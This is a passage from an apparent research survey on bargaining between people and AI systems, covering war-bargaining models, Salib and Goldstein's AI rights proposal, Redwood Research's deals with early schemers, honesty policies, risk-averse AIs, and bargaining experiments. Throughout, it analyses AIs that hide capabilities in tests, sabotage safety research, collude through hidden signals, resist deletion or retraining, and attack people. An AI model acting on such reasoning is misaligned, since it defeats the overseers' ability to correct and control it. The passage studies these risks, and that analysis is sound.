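If the chance is 0.3 now, the limit on the later chance is 0.75. Goldstein proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities, and a cap that kept the later chance below 0.75 would remove the reason to fight in this example. Goldstein also cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational parties can often keep bargaining as power shifts gradually, so sudden jumps in capability are more dangerous than steady growth.

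The same formula shows that people can lose their chance to act. If the AI will eventually have a 95% chance of winning, people gain by fighting only while its present chance is below 40%. Once its chance passes that level, people are too weak for a fight to be worth it, and they must accept whatever the AI later offers. An AI that understood this would have a reason to hide how strong it was going to become. Aydin Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) finds that even an AI that cares about people may hide its abilities in tests if it values continuing to run and expects people to halt any system that proves too capable.

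People and AIs would find it hard to bargain over the shift in power. An off switch makes the AI weaker and permission to improve itself makes it stronger, so Goldstein argues that any compromise on either would change the balance of power that both sides were bargaining from. Powell (2006) traces preventive wars, first strikes and disputes over strategically valuable territory to the same basic mechanism.

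*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game between people and an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human work. People either trust the AGI or try to shut it down, and the AGI either cooperates or fights. If fighting is at least as good for the AGI as peace, conflict is the only equilibrium. But the game doesn't let either side offer the other a share of what is at stake. In Fearon's model, people could avoid conflict by offering a share to an AI with a 75% chance of winning, provided its power stayed the same. Conflict becomes hard to avoid when no present offer can make up for what the AI will later be able to take.

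A promise may help even if people do not fully trust it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not trample them if AI gave it a decisive advantage. It concludes that this would be very difficult if the rivals were confident of the worst, but partial reassurance could prevent a war if they were unsure. In the two-period example, people who receive everything now and a promise of 0.4 later do better by keeping the peace if they think the AI is at least two-thirds likely to keep its word. It may be hard to convince them of that, because a dishonest AI can make the same promise without giving anything up. A promise of more than 0.45 should make people suspicious, since an AI that meant to keep it would be better off fighting now.

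All of this treats humanity as a single player, but people and companies have competing interests. "Fighting" a young AI might only mean switching it off, yet a company that does so may lose the market to a rival that does not. People could therefore miss their chance to act even if they all understood the numbers.

### Whether the AI would rather trade

People may be able to offer AIs their work as well as an end to fighting. According to the theory of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, they get two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets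 a video for 10 joules instead of 20. Any price between one and four hamburgers per video benefits both.

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, uses this theory to argue that people could prosper alongside AIs that outdo them at every task. Computing power is limited, so it makes economic sense to use it where it is most valuable and leave other work to people. Smith thinks it possible, and perhaps even likely, that the vast majority of people will have well-paid jobs (quoted in the IC² Institute's *Will AI Really Replace Our Jobs?*). Reposting the essay two years later, Smith complained that many readers had taken this for a certainty.

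Comparative advantage ensures gains from trade, but it doesn't ensure that people get enough of them to live on. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages in that economy approach the value of the computing that would replace the worker. If a chip that rents for $200 an hour can do an hour of someone's work in a tenth of an hour, an employer will pay up to $20 for that hour of work. If better software cuts the chip time to a thousandth of an hour, the limit falls to 20 cents. Smith's argument depends on chips staying scarce enough to keep the rent high, and Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, warns that wages could fall too low for people to live on.

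*AGI will not make labor worthless* makes the optimistic case that people will own AIs and spend the profits on things other people make, but it accepts that guaranteed work may not pay enough to eat. The usual warning is what happened to horses, which could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived. Mohseni notes that the United States still lost most of its horses and mules.

Trade also assumes that each side keeps its property until it agrees to a swap. An AI that took the person's 10,000 joules could make 500 cat videos with them, instead of trading for one. The example also leaves out the ingredients. A real hamburger contains about a million joules of food energy, and producing it takes land and sunlight that an AI might want for something else. As Mohseni points out, Smith allows that letting people starve and building more AI could be profitable if energy can be turned into more computing.

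### Why people do not trade with ants

Sceptics of trade between AIs and people often say that people do not trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) thinks they misunderstand why. Ants could do much useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, finding leaks in walls or chasing other insects off crops. People cannot take these services by force, since killing ants yields only dirt and crumbs.

The price looks reasonable too. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost roughly $3 in sugar, and Grace guesses that $5 would tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants that strips a 1.5-kilogram carcass in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day, which Grace estimates is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. Light cleaning by a person costs about $35 an hour.

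Grace concludes that the obstacle to trading with ants is communication. People can't tell ants what to do or what they would get in return, and ants may not be able to remember a bargain for five minutes. AIs and people can talk to each other, so they would not face this obstacle. Even an unskilled creature has something to offer if it understands the bargain, because it can get out of the way and save the stronger party the effort of killing it.

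This is a good reply to the claim that the powerful never trade with the weak, but it gives less reason to think the weak would do well. Ants that could promise to leave a kitchen might get a plate of honey in return, but never anything that cost the householder more than poison. Fearon's limit applies here too, since the weaker side can demand at most the resources it would take to remove it, and a more capable AI could probably remove people with fewer resources. A commenter on *Comparative advantage and AI* similarly argues that people might wipe out mosquitoes even if they could make deals with them.

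Grace also concedes that ants can do things people cannot, whereas AIs will probably eventually be able to do everything people do. Grace doubts this will happen at the same time as AIs become very powerful, and people might stay useful in many small ways for a while.

### What an AI that needs nothing would leave people

Mohseni combines people's usefulness with their ability to do harm in a single condition. Consider an AI that cares only about its own goal. It will leave people at least as well off as they were before AI only if

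share people need < output lost without people + damage people could do

with the last two measured as fractions of what the AI could produce. Suppose people need 20% of resources. If the AI would lose 30% of its output without them, it can afford to pay them enough. If it would lose only 10%, and they could destroy another 5%, it can't.

The AI's capability does not appear directly in this condition. A very capable AI still has to pay human technicians if it depends on them, while a less capable one with its own robots and power stations does not. Capability does affect the damage term, because the ability to destroy a fixed amount is less of a threat to an AI that produces more. Better technology also lowers the share that people need. In Mohseni's model, people who can use resources ten times as productively need only a tenth as much to live as well as before.

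Being cheap to keep is no protection if the AI needs nothing, fears nothing and does not care about people, since whatever it leaves them is still a loss to it. If it does care, the question is how much. Suppose that it gives human welfare a weight of α and its own goal a weight of 1 − α, and that keeping people at their old standard of living costs r units of its goal for each unit of human welfare. It will do so only if

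α ≥ r/(1 + r)

A weight of 50% is enough when r is 1, but the weight must be at least 99% when r is 99. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to refuse people even a small share, and in this model they are right if r keeps growing. Mohseni expects r to grow when the AI's goal is open-ended, because such a goal can use any amount of resources, while people's need for food, land and energy can't fall below some minimum. If the AI's goal is limited, or people's needs shrink as fast as the AI's uses for resources expand, a modest amount of care could be enough.

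Competition between AIs could erode that care. If AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep, one that leaves 10% to people will grow more slowly than one that leaves them nothing. If monitors caught half of the selfish AIs, they would have to confiscate at least a fifth of the resources of each one caught to cancel this advantage. Canceling it becomes harder if more capable AIs are better at avoiding detection.

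Matthew Barnett has objected that an AI with no need for people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if the AI could get everything it wanted elsewhere, but replies that an AI could make people poorer without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy. Mohseni also doubts that law would protect people for long unless the AI still stood to lose a lot by breaking it, or whoever enforced it cared about them. Peter Salib and Goldstein, whose proposal to let AIs own property and make contracts is covered in the next section, set aside AIs so capable that they need nothing from people and risk nothing by destroying them.

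## The view that law and credible promises can sustain cooperation

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) is mainly concerned with AIs of roughly human ability, within a wide margin. On its account, such AIs will keep the peace if they gain more from it than from fighting, even if they care nothing for people or for keeping their word. The paper argues that the law can make peace the better option by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue, as companies already can. Others propose private deals with AIs, rules against lying to them, and training that would make them settle for small, safe payments.

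### Why each side would attack

Under current law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. If the AI shares 40% of the company's goals, the company would rather run one that shares 80%, and it is legally free to delete or retrain the AI it has. An AI that can plan ahead will expect this and has a reason to prevent it.

Salib and Goldstein model people and an AI as two players who can each attack or ignore the other. People attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it, and the AI attacks by permanently removing people's power to interfere. In each cell of the payoff table, the first number is the AI's payoff and the second is people's.

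| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by holding back. If people hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Whatever people do, the AI does better by attacking, so attacking is its dominant strategy. The same is true for people, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Threatening the AI with legal penalties would not change its choice, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

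Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact size, but that order is an assumption. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, each side would attack only if it feared the other was about to. If a war left both sides with less than 0, the game would be chicken. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

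### Why a right not to be harmed is not enough

Suppose the law stopped companies from deleting or reprogramming an AI without good reason, but still let them make it work all day. People would choose between exploiting the AI and leaving it alone, and the AI would choose between attacking and obeying. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI that obeys while people exploit it gets 1,500, and people get 3,500.

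While people exploit the AI and it obeys, neither side gains by changing course. The AI would get only 1,000 by fighting, and people would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone. But this peace lasts only while people keep exploiting the AI. If they left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them and only 3,000 by obeying.

The arrangement is also fragile. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it, so the two sides must have more than 4,000 to divide. If the gain from attacking a peaceful opponent falls from 5,000 to 3,999, no version of the right can keep the peace. That threshold depends heavily on the invented numbers, but there is a more general problem. Everything the right gives the AI comes out of people's share, so the AI would know that people would always be tempted to take the right back.

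### Many small exchanges

Unlike a bare right, a contract benefits both sides. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power that it can use as it likes. Without courts, each side would be tempted to take what the other provided and give nothing in return. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. Each side gets 3 if both deliver, but a side that cheats while the other delivers gets 5. If the victim can sue, the cheat has to pay damages and ends up with 2, so both sides do better by delivering.

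No court could enforce a promise not to attack, because whoever broke the promise and won would also control the courts, and there might be nobody left to sue. Salib and Goldstein therefore expect courts to restrain a powerful AI only indirectly, by enforcing ordinary contracts. The AI would hold back from attacking because it would lose all its future trade.

Each exchange gives each side 3, and an attack ends the exchanges for good. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could get from a successful surprise attack.

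This sum counts a gain in ten years' time as fully as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would in general just mean that more exchanges were needed, but that is true only up to a point. If each exchange is worth a fraction d less than the one before, then all of them together are worth

3 + 3(1 − d) + 3(1 − d)² + … = 3/d

This is more than 5,000 only if d is below 0.0006. With one exchange a day, an AI could discount the future by up to about 20% a year and still prefer trade to attack. With one exchange a week, the limit is about 3% a year. The argument therefore works only if trade is frequent. That seems plausible for AIs that work around the clock, and Salib and Goldstein imagine many billions of contracts.

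The discount also has to cover the chance that trade will stop, perhaps because people have nothing left to sell. Salib and Goldstein, like Smith, think people could still have work to sell if AIs are short of chips, but an AI short of electricity would gain more by taking the power people need to live. If both sides knew the date of the last exchange, backward induction would lead them to attack at once, so the peaceful result needs a game with no known end.

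Even when trade is worth more than a successful attack, either side will still attack if it expects the other to. Suppose that long-run trade is worth V to the AI, and that the AI thinks people will trade with probability q and otherwise attack. Trading is worth qV on average, and attacking is worth 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q). The AI should therefore trade only if

q > 1,000/(V − 4,000)

| Exchanges the AI expects | Value of trade (V) | Trust needed (q) |
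| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,334 | 10,002 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 4% |

Peace would therefore require almost perfect trust at 1,667 exchanges. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights before AIs become dangerous, when people could still force them to work. People would lose that advantage by granting the rights, so doing it would be more convincing than a promise.

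Proponents of this view also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between groups. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But neither group in these cases was far more capable than the other, so the evidence applies better to AIs near the human level than to much stronger ones.

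### What AIs might do with property

An AI with savings could spend them on weapons, political influence or making itself more capable. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the right to copy or improve themselves freely, and any general right to privacy. They would ban AIs from buying weapons or influence and make them report how they use computing power. An AI with property has something to lose, so fines could deter it. Salib and Goldstein would set each fine by how much the offence helped the AI to escape control, because such an offence may do no harm until it is too late. People could also prepare a way to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs much more than people.

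All of this depends on catching AIs that break the rules, which will be harder if they are good at hiding what they do. Salib and Goldstein reply that property rights are still more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. In their model, an AI with some chance of winning will attack if it has no rights, so at worst the rights postpone a war. They acknowledge that the delay could be dangerous if the AI used it to become unbeatable. Their reply also depends on the model's assumption that an AI without rights would attack. If people could keep such an AI under control by other means, giving it property would only add to the danger.

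### Deals with AIs that are too weak to take over

Changing the law takes years, and a company may need an AI's cooperation sooner. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes private deals with AIs that secretly pursue their own goals but have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. The company would want such an AI to reveal that it is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers intended, and to stop sabotaging safety research, point out security holes and explain any signals that copies of it use to collude. In return, the company would give money to a foundation that promotes the AI's interests, as long as those interests are harmless.

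Such an AI has poor alternatives. A more capable model, probably with different goals, will soon replace it. It could secretly try to influence its successor's training, but even its developers, who could work openly, failed to give it the goals they wanted. It could also help a later AI take over and hope for a reward, but it cannot negotiate with an AI that does not exist yet.

Suppose, for example, that the early AI has a 1% chance of ending up in control, a later misaligned AI has a 30% chance and people have a 69% chance. With the early AI's help, people could cut the later AI's chance to 10% and raise their own to 90%. If they promised the early AI 5% of whatever they ended up with and kept their promise, its expected share would rise from 1% to 4.5%, and theirs would rise from 69% to 85.5%. The early AI would still expect to gain if it thought there was only a 25% chance that people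 would keep their promise.

A company has no authority to promise anyone 5% of the future, so it would have to offer much less or bring in governments. The opportunity for a deal may also be brief. If capabilities jump suddenly, AIs could go almost directly from being weak enough to control without a deal to being too strong to be tempted by anything people could reasonably offer.

People also have to trust the AI. They can immediately check some of what they buy, such as a security hole or a demonstration that the AI can hide its reasoning, but they may not be able to judge its safety research for years. Redwood Research would therefore hold back most of the payment until people could tell whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI also may not remember the deal, because AIs normally don't remember earlier conversations. Redwood would prefer to solve this by training the AI on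 documents that describe the agreement.

According to Redwood, the biggest obstacle is that the AI may not be able to trust people. It has to reveal its goals first, and the company could then retrain it and keep the money. The AI cannot go to court, and it will normally forget the negotiation while the company keeps a record. A larger offer makes up for some of this doubt, but one that is too generous is hard to believe. A foundation would help, because the AI would mainly have to trust its trustees, whose job would be to represent the AI. Small payments that the AI could spend immediately would also help, since nobody could take them back.

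### Making offers that an AI can believe

AI companies often test their models in invented situations and can also train false beliefs into them, so an AI that receives a generous offer has good reason to suspect a test. This makes experiments on deals hard to interpret. For example, researchers have offered Claude a deal for admitting that it objected to one of Anthropic's policies instead of pretending to go along with it. A model that expected to be retrained instead of paid would have a reason to keep pretending, so turning down the deal would not show that it had no objection.

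In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden suggests that companies should never fake the kinds of offer they may one day need an AI to believe. They could choose a string of text and use it only when telling the truth. They could also promise to compensate any AI that loses out by helping them, especially if they had misled it. An AI that believed this promise could treat every offer as real, because the company would make up its losses if the offer was false.

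Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turns these ideas into rules an AI company could adopt. The company would promise not to lie in any text between two special tags. Only a few authorised employees could use the tags, and the company would filter them out of everything users typed. Each quarter, a compliance officer would review every use and publish a report. The company would also keep the weights (the numbers that make up the model) of every model it deployed, so it could compensate the model later.

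The draft would allow false statements between the tags in two cases. They could appear in the text that models first learn from, since that text includes public discussion of the policy. The company could also use them to test some models, provided it had trained those models not to trust statements between the tags. Outside the tags, researchers could still invent scenarios, but they could not make fake offers of cooperation to a model that did not know about the policy. This restriction would rule out some useful experiments, such as promising a model a reward for revealing its goals just to see what it does.

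An AI might still suspect that the honesty policy itself was fake. Forethought recommends adopting one early, so that years of public discussion end up in the training data, and promising not to filter out reports of violations. It thinks advanced models will plausibly be able to tell real discussions from fabricated ones. An AI that did AI research would be especially able to judge how hard the evidence was to fake, but the same expertise would help it work out which kinds of bad work people could not detect. An honesty policy also cannot stop a later owner or government from taking the AI's money, even if everyone who made the promise was sincere.

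### AIs that prefer a small, safe payment

How much people would have to pay an AI not to rebel depends on how it values gambles. A risk-neutral AI values a 50% chance of controlling everything as much as owning half of everything for certain, and nobody could credibly promise it that much. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. In its main example, an AI with wealth of w dollars has a utility of

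u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This gives $40 a utility of 0.33 and $100 a utility of 0.63. The AI would therefore take $40 for certain over a 50% chance of $100, which is worth only 0.32 to it. Its utility never exceeds 1, however rich it becomes, so a 50% chance of controlling the world is worth at most 0.5, slightly less than $70 for certain.

The AI may doubt that people will pay. Let p be the probability that a rebellion succeeds and q the probability that people pay if the AI cooperates, and suppose that the AI ends up with nothing if the rebellion fails or people do not pay. The AI will cooperate for a payment of x dollars if

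q(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > p, which means x > 100 × ln(q/(q − p))

The table uses p = 50%. The last column gives the share of everything that a risk-neutral AI would want instead.

| Chance that people pay (q) | Payment to the risk-averse AI | Share for a risk-neutral AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | $394 | 98% |
| 60% | $180 | 83% |
| 75% | $110 | 67% |
| 90% | $82 | 56% |
| 50% or less | no sum is enough | no share is enough |

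The $394 figure is the paper's own estimate, and is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times more, in case people have misjudged the AI. Each running copy would need its own wage unless the copies valued one another's money as their own.

Developers would not have to hit the 0.01 in the formula exactly. At 0.000001, the payment rises to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be affordable if the AI's work was valuable enough. Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because an extremely risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

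The last row of the table shows the proposal's main weakness. An AI that is nearly certain of winning will rebel whatever people offer, because no promise can be more certain than its chance of winning. The proposal is therefore meant for AIs that still have a real chance of failing. Such an AI cares much more about whether people will pay than about how much, which makes honesty more important. A criminal or a rival could buy its help just as cheaply. According to the paper, the AI would probably trust its developer more than outsiders, but the developer would have to earn that trust by actually paying.

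Paying AIs could also reward misalignment. Redwood Research suggests that companies should perhaps pay only AIs that really are scheming and can help. An honest AI would then earn nothing, while others would have a reason to invent a secret goal, or to plant a security hole and sell the information later. Asking for evidence that people can check would prevent some false confessions, but it wouldn't stop an AI from planting a security hole. A regular wage for every AI that behaves well, as *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes, avoids most of this problem. A well-aligned AI would probably spend its wages on things that people value anyway.

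By Samin's definition, paying an AI a wage for not rebelling is not giving in to a threat if the AI would rebel for its own benefit, though it may look that way. But if companies paid more to AIs that seemed more likely to rebel, AIs might learn to seem more rebellious than they are. Paying all of them at the same rate would remove that incentive.

Developers would also have to make the training work. They could offer an AI choices between real gambles, reward it for choosing according to the formula, and let it spend its winnings under supervision. The paper cites early experiments with language models in which risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomical ones. Developers could also train an AI on gambles with prizes below $1,000 and test it on prizes of up to $100,000. They cannot safely test it on a real opportunity to take over the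 world, and an AI that wanted such an opportunity might choose cautiously in training to get it.

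## Whether greater capability brings a larger share

Deals like those in the previous section would leave people well off only if they kept a decent part of the surplus. That depends on how much a more capable bargainer can win from a less capable one. A more capable agent may lose less by waiting, predict better what the other side will accept, find better alternatives to a deal, or be better at talking, by opening with the right price and arguing well for it. Game theory has fairly clear results on the first three, and some of them favour the less capable side. The evidence on talking comes from experiments, most of which involved AI agents bargaining only with each other.

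### Patience and speed

Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, described in the first section, gives a formula for how much patience is worth. Two players divide a sum of 1. One unit received next round is worth d₁ now to the first player and d₂ now to the second. A player whose d is 0.9 loses a tenth of the value by waiting one round.

Suppose that the first player always proposes to keep x and the second always proposes to keep y. Each offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless, so

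1 − x = d₂y and 1 − y = d₁x

Putting the second equation into the first gives the share of whoever makes the opening offer:

x = (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂)

| First player's d₁ | Second player's d₂ | First player's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 53% |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 92% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50% |

Two equally patient players split the sum almost evenly, with slightly more going to the one who makes the first offer. But if each round of delay reduces the sum's value by 1% for one player and 10% for the other, the more patient player gets more than nine tenths of it, no matter who makes the first offer.

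The kind of patience that matters here depends on how much whoever gains from the deal would lose by waiting. An AI agent does not get tired of haggling, but if it is selling a house for someone who has to move by Friday, it is as impatient as its client. The early AI in Redwood Research's proposal is also impatient, however fast it thinks, because it expects a newer model to replace it soon.

Being faster can sometimes give a bargainer the same advantage as being more patient. Suppose a deal loses 10% of its value to both sides each day, and a person needs a day to prepare a counter-offer while an AI agent needs a tenth of a day. If the person refuses the agent's offer, a day passes before the next one, so d₂ is 0.9. If the agent refuses the person's offer, only a tenth of a day passes, so d₁ is about 0.99. The agent gets 91% if it makes the first offer, although neither side minds waiting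 more than the other.

The advantage reverses if the person is slow at reading instead. Suppose they need a day to understand each of the agent's offers, but can then refuse and make a counter-offer immediately. The agent answers at once, so the person loses nothing by refusing, and d₂ is 1. When the agent refuses, it must wait a day for the person to read its new offer, so d₁ is 0.9. The formula then gives the agent nothing. If reading and preparing take equally long, the split is close to even, however fast the agent is.

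All of these figures are based on the assumption that both sides maximise their own payoffs and know how much the other loses from delay, but many people would refuse an offer of 9%.

### Prediction against a stubborn opponent

Prediction helps an agent that makes the final offer. The agent that Gal and colleagues built outscored human proposers because it could estimate what people would accept. But being able to work out the best reply can be a handicap against an opponent that has already fixed its behaviour.

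Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, studied a repeated game between an unbounded player, who can work out anything, and a bounded one. The bounded player must use a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's latest move determines which state comes next. Tit for tat, for example, needs only two states. The automaton must also be connected, meaning the opponent can steer it from any state to any other.

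The unbounded player does not know at first which automaton it faces, but it can find out by experimenting. It tries sequences of moves, builds a model of how the automaton responds, and plays the best reply to that model. It can keep experimenting, less and less often, in case it has missed a better reply. If the game never ends and only the long-run average payoff counts, these experiments do not lower the player's payoff. Because the automaton is connected, they also cannot do permanent damage, such as setting off a punishment that never stops.

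In the long run, the unbounded player therefore earns as much as if it had known the automaton from the start. No other strategy could earn more against any automaton, so its dominant strategy is to learn which automaton it faces and then play the best reply.

The bounded player, or whoever designs its automaton, can foresee that the opponent will end up playing the best reply to whichever automaton it faces. The bounded player should therefore pick the automaton whose best reply benefits that player most. Gilboa and Samet describe this as a way for the weaker player to "blackmail" the stronger one.

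Suppose, for example, that two drivers repeatedly play the game of chicken from the first section, and the bounded one uses a single-state automaton that always drives on. The unbounded driver may crash a few times while learning this. After that it swerves every time, because losing 1 is better than losing 100. The automaton then gets 5 a round, whereas two drivers who took turns swerving would average 2 each. The automaton has no intelligence, but it gets the larger share because its opponent is intelligent enough to adapt. Extortion strategies in the prisoner's dilemma exploit adaptable opponents in much the same way.

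How far this applies to people and AI agents depends on the assumptions. In an endless game, any finite number of early crashes has no effect on the average payoff. In a real game, each crash leaves the stubborn driver 102 worse off than a round of taking turns would have. It gains only 3 for each later round it wins, so it must win 34 later rounds to make up for one crash.

The bounded player must also be unable to change its mind, so this kind of stubbornness needs commitment as much as any threat does. A person who wanted to exploit a cleverer AI agent this way would do better to let a simple program decide than to rely on their own resolve.

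The theorem also requires the unbounded player to treat the automaton as given. If the other side is still choosing its automaton, a reputation for refusing some threats could lead it to choose a less aggressive one, which is why Samin and Yudkowsky would not have a capable agent simply play the best reply. The theorem refutes the idea that the more intelligent player must come out ahead, but it does not show how often stubbornness would work against an agent that had thought about it.

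Stubbornness is useless in a zero-sum game, where whatever one player gains the other loses. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a penny if the coins match, and the other wins it if they differ. An automaton that follows a fixed rule will lose every round once its opponent has learned it. Gilboa and Samet prove that in any repeated zero-sum game, the unbounded player can hold the automaton to its security level, the minimum that it can guarantee itself. A person could do better in matching pennies by tossing the coin, since even a more intelligent opponent can't predict a fair toss. Bargaining is not zero-sum because both sides lose if they fail to agree, and that shared loss gives the stubborn player leverage.

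### When computing power wins

Gilboa and Samet's unbounded player loses nothing by thinking longer. Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, reduce a player's payoff for the time it spends computing. In their model, a player who computes for t steps before moving keeps only a fraction (1 − δ)ᵗ of the payoff, where δ is small and depends on the player's computer. If two players each lose half the payoff every second, and one has a computer that is a million times faster, the faster player loses a million times less with each step, which in effect makes it the more patient player.

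Suppose one player can do a million steps a second and the other a trillion, and finding the best move takes a billion steps. The slower player needs about 17 minutes, by which time its payoff is practically zero. The faster player needs a thousandth of a second and keeps more than 99.9% of its payoff. In a negotiation that depended on this kind of calculation, such as finding the cheapest of many delivery schedules, the player with more computing power would win easily.

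But the more capable player does not win everything, even in this model. In the paper's main example, Alice sends Bob a whole number, and Bob wins by finding its prime factors. In ordinary game theory Bob always wins, because the factors exist and he can name them. Once computing time reduces a player's payoff, there is an equilibrium in which Alice wins, provided that typical numbers of the kind she can quickly produce are hard to factor. This holds even if Bob's computer is much faster, as long as its advantage is not too extreme. For example, Bob's speed could be the square of Alice's, such as a trillion to her million.

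A player with less computing power can therefore win by setting a problem that is much easier to pose than to solve. This may not help people much when they bargain with AI agents, because the AI could just as well set the problem. Drafting a thousand-page contract with one harmful clause takes less work than finding the clause. People would probably need AI agents of their own to read it.

### People, language models and purpose-built programs in one game

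Fortnow and Santhanam's players each make a single move, and their results concern who wins, not how two sides divide a surplus. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how well good prediction works in actual trading. The researchers recruited 216 people to trade coloured chips in groups of three, then had AI agents play from the same starting positions.

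Each player began with 10 chips of every colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone. For each other colour, every player had a private value between 10 cents and $1. If a player who valued blue chips at 20 cents swapped one for a green chip from a player who valued blue chips at 90 cents, the first would gain 30 cents and the second 40 cents. Players took turns proposing swaps, three times each, and the other two players could accept or refuse. People kept their gains from one of their two games as a cash bonus.

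Some of the AI agents were 2024 language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Others were Bayesian programs the researchers wrote for this game. A Bayesian program starts with every set of values the other players might have. It rules out the sets that don't fit what those players accept and refuse, and proposes the swap with the highest expected gain for itself.

The Bayesian programs usually asked for more chips than they gave, and the other players often refused. Even so, their groups achieved 74% to 80% of the largest possible gain, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o achieved 54% to 69%, and Gemini 42% to 45%. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, while the language models often offered more chips than they asked for, up to five for one. The models also proposed swaps that would have lost them money more often than people did, and they tended to use up their chips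 early, so they could not take better offers later.

These results are weaker evidence that good predictors beat people than they may seem. Each kind of player bargained only with its own kind, so the percentages measure what three similar players gained together, not what one kind took from another. The Bayesian programs also accepted any swap that gained them anything. This works well in a group of Bayesian programs, because none of them rejects a profitable swap as unfair. People might have rejected the same lopsided proposals far more often.

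### Better alternatives

An agent can also use its abilities before the talks begin, by finding something better to fall back on. Under Nash's rule, a bargainer gains 50 cents for every dollar by which its fallback improves. Suppose that a buyer needs a machine part that costs the seller $100 to make, and that the seller has no other customer. Other suppliers quote prices spread evenly between $100 and $200. On average, the lowest of n quotes is

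100 + 100/(n + 1)

A buyer who collects three quotes can expect a fallback price of $125 and so pays the seller about $112.50. With nine quotes, the fallback is $110 and the buyer pays $105. An agent that collects 99 quotes has a fallback of $101 and pays about $100.50. The agent pays less than a person collecting quotes by telephone, but most of the saving comes from the first nine quotes.

The seller could also use an AI agent to look for other customers. If both sides have excellent alternatives, they gain little by dealing with each other in particular, so bargaining skill matters less. Capability matters most when only one side has few alternatives, as when an employer's agent can interview thousands of applicants who each have few jobs to choose from.

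### Stronger and weaker agents in a real market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tests fairly directly whether a better model gets better prices. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's Slack channels without consulting the employees.

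Anthropic ran four markets in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. People exchanged actual goods in only one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

The table shows the effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if the two models were equally good.

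| Outcome | Difference with Opus | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of an item that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku in the other | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Price received as seller, allowing for the buyer's model | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer, allowing for the seller's model | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

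The average price was $20.05, so having the better model was worth about 12% to 13% of the price to a buyer or a seller. The sums are small, but every agent had the same budget and the same people to deal with, so the gaps probably reflect how well the models judged prices and haggled. But Opus may have been better at picking which deals to pursue, in which case the last two rows overstate its skill at haggling.

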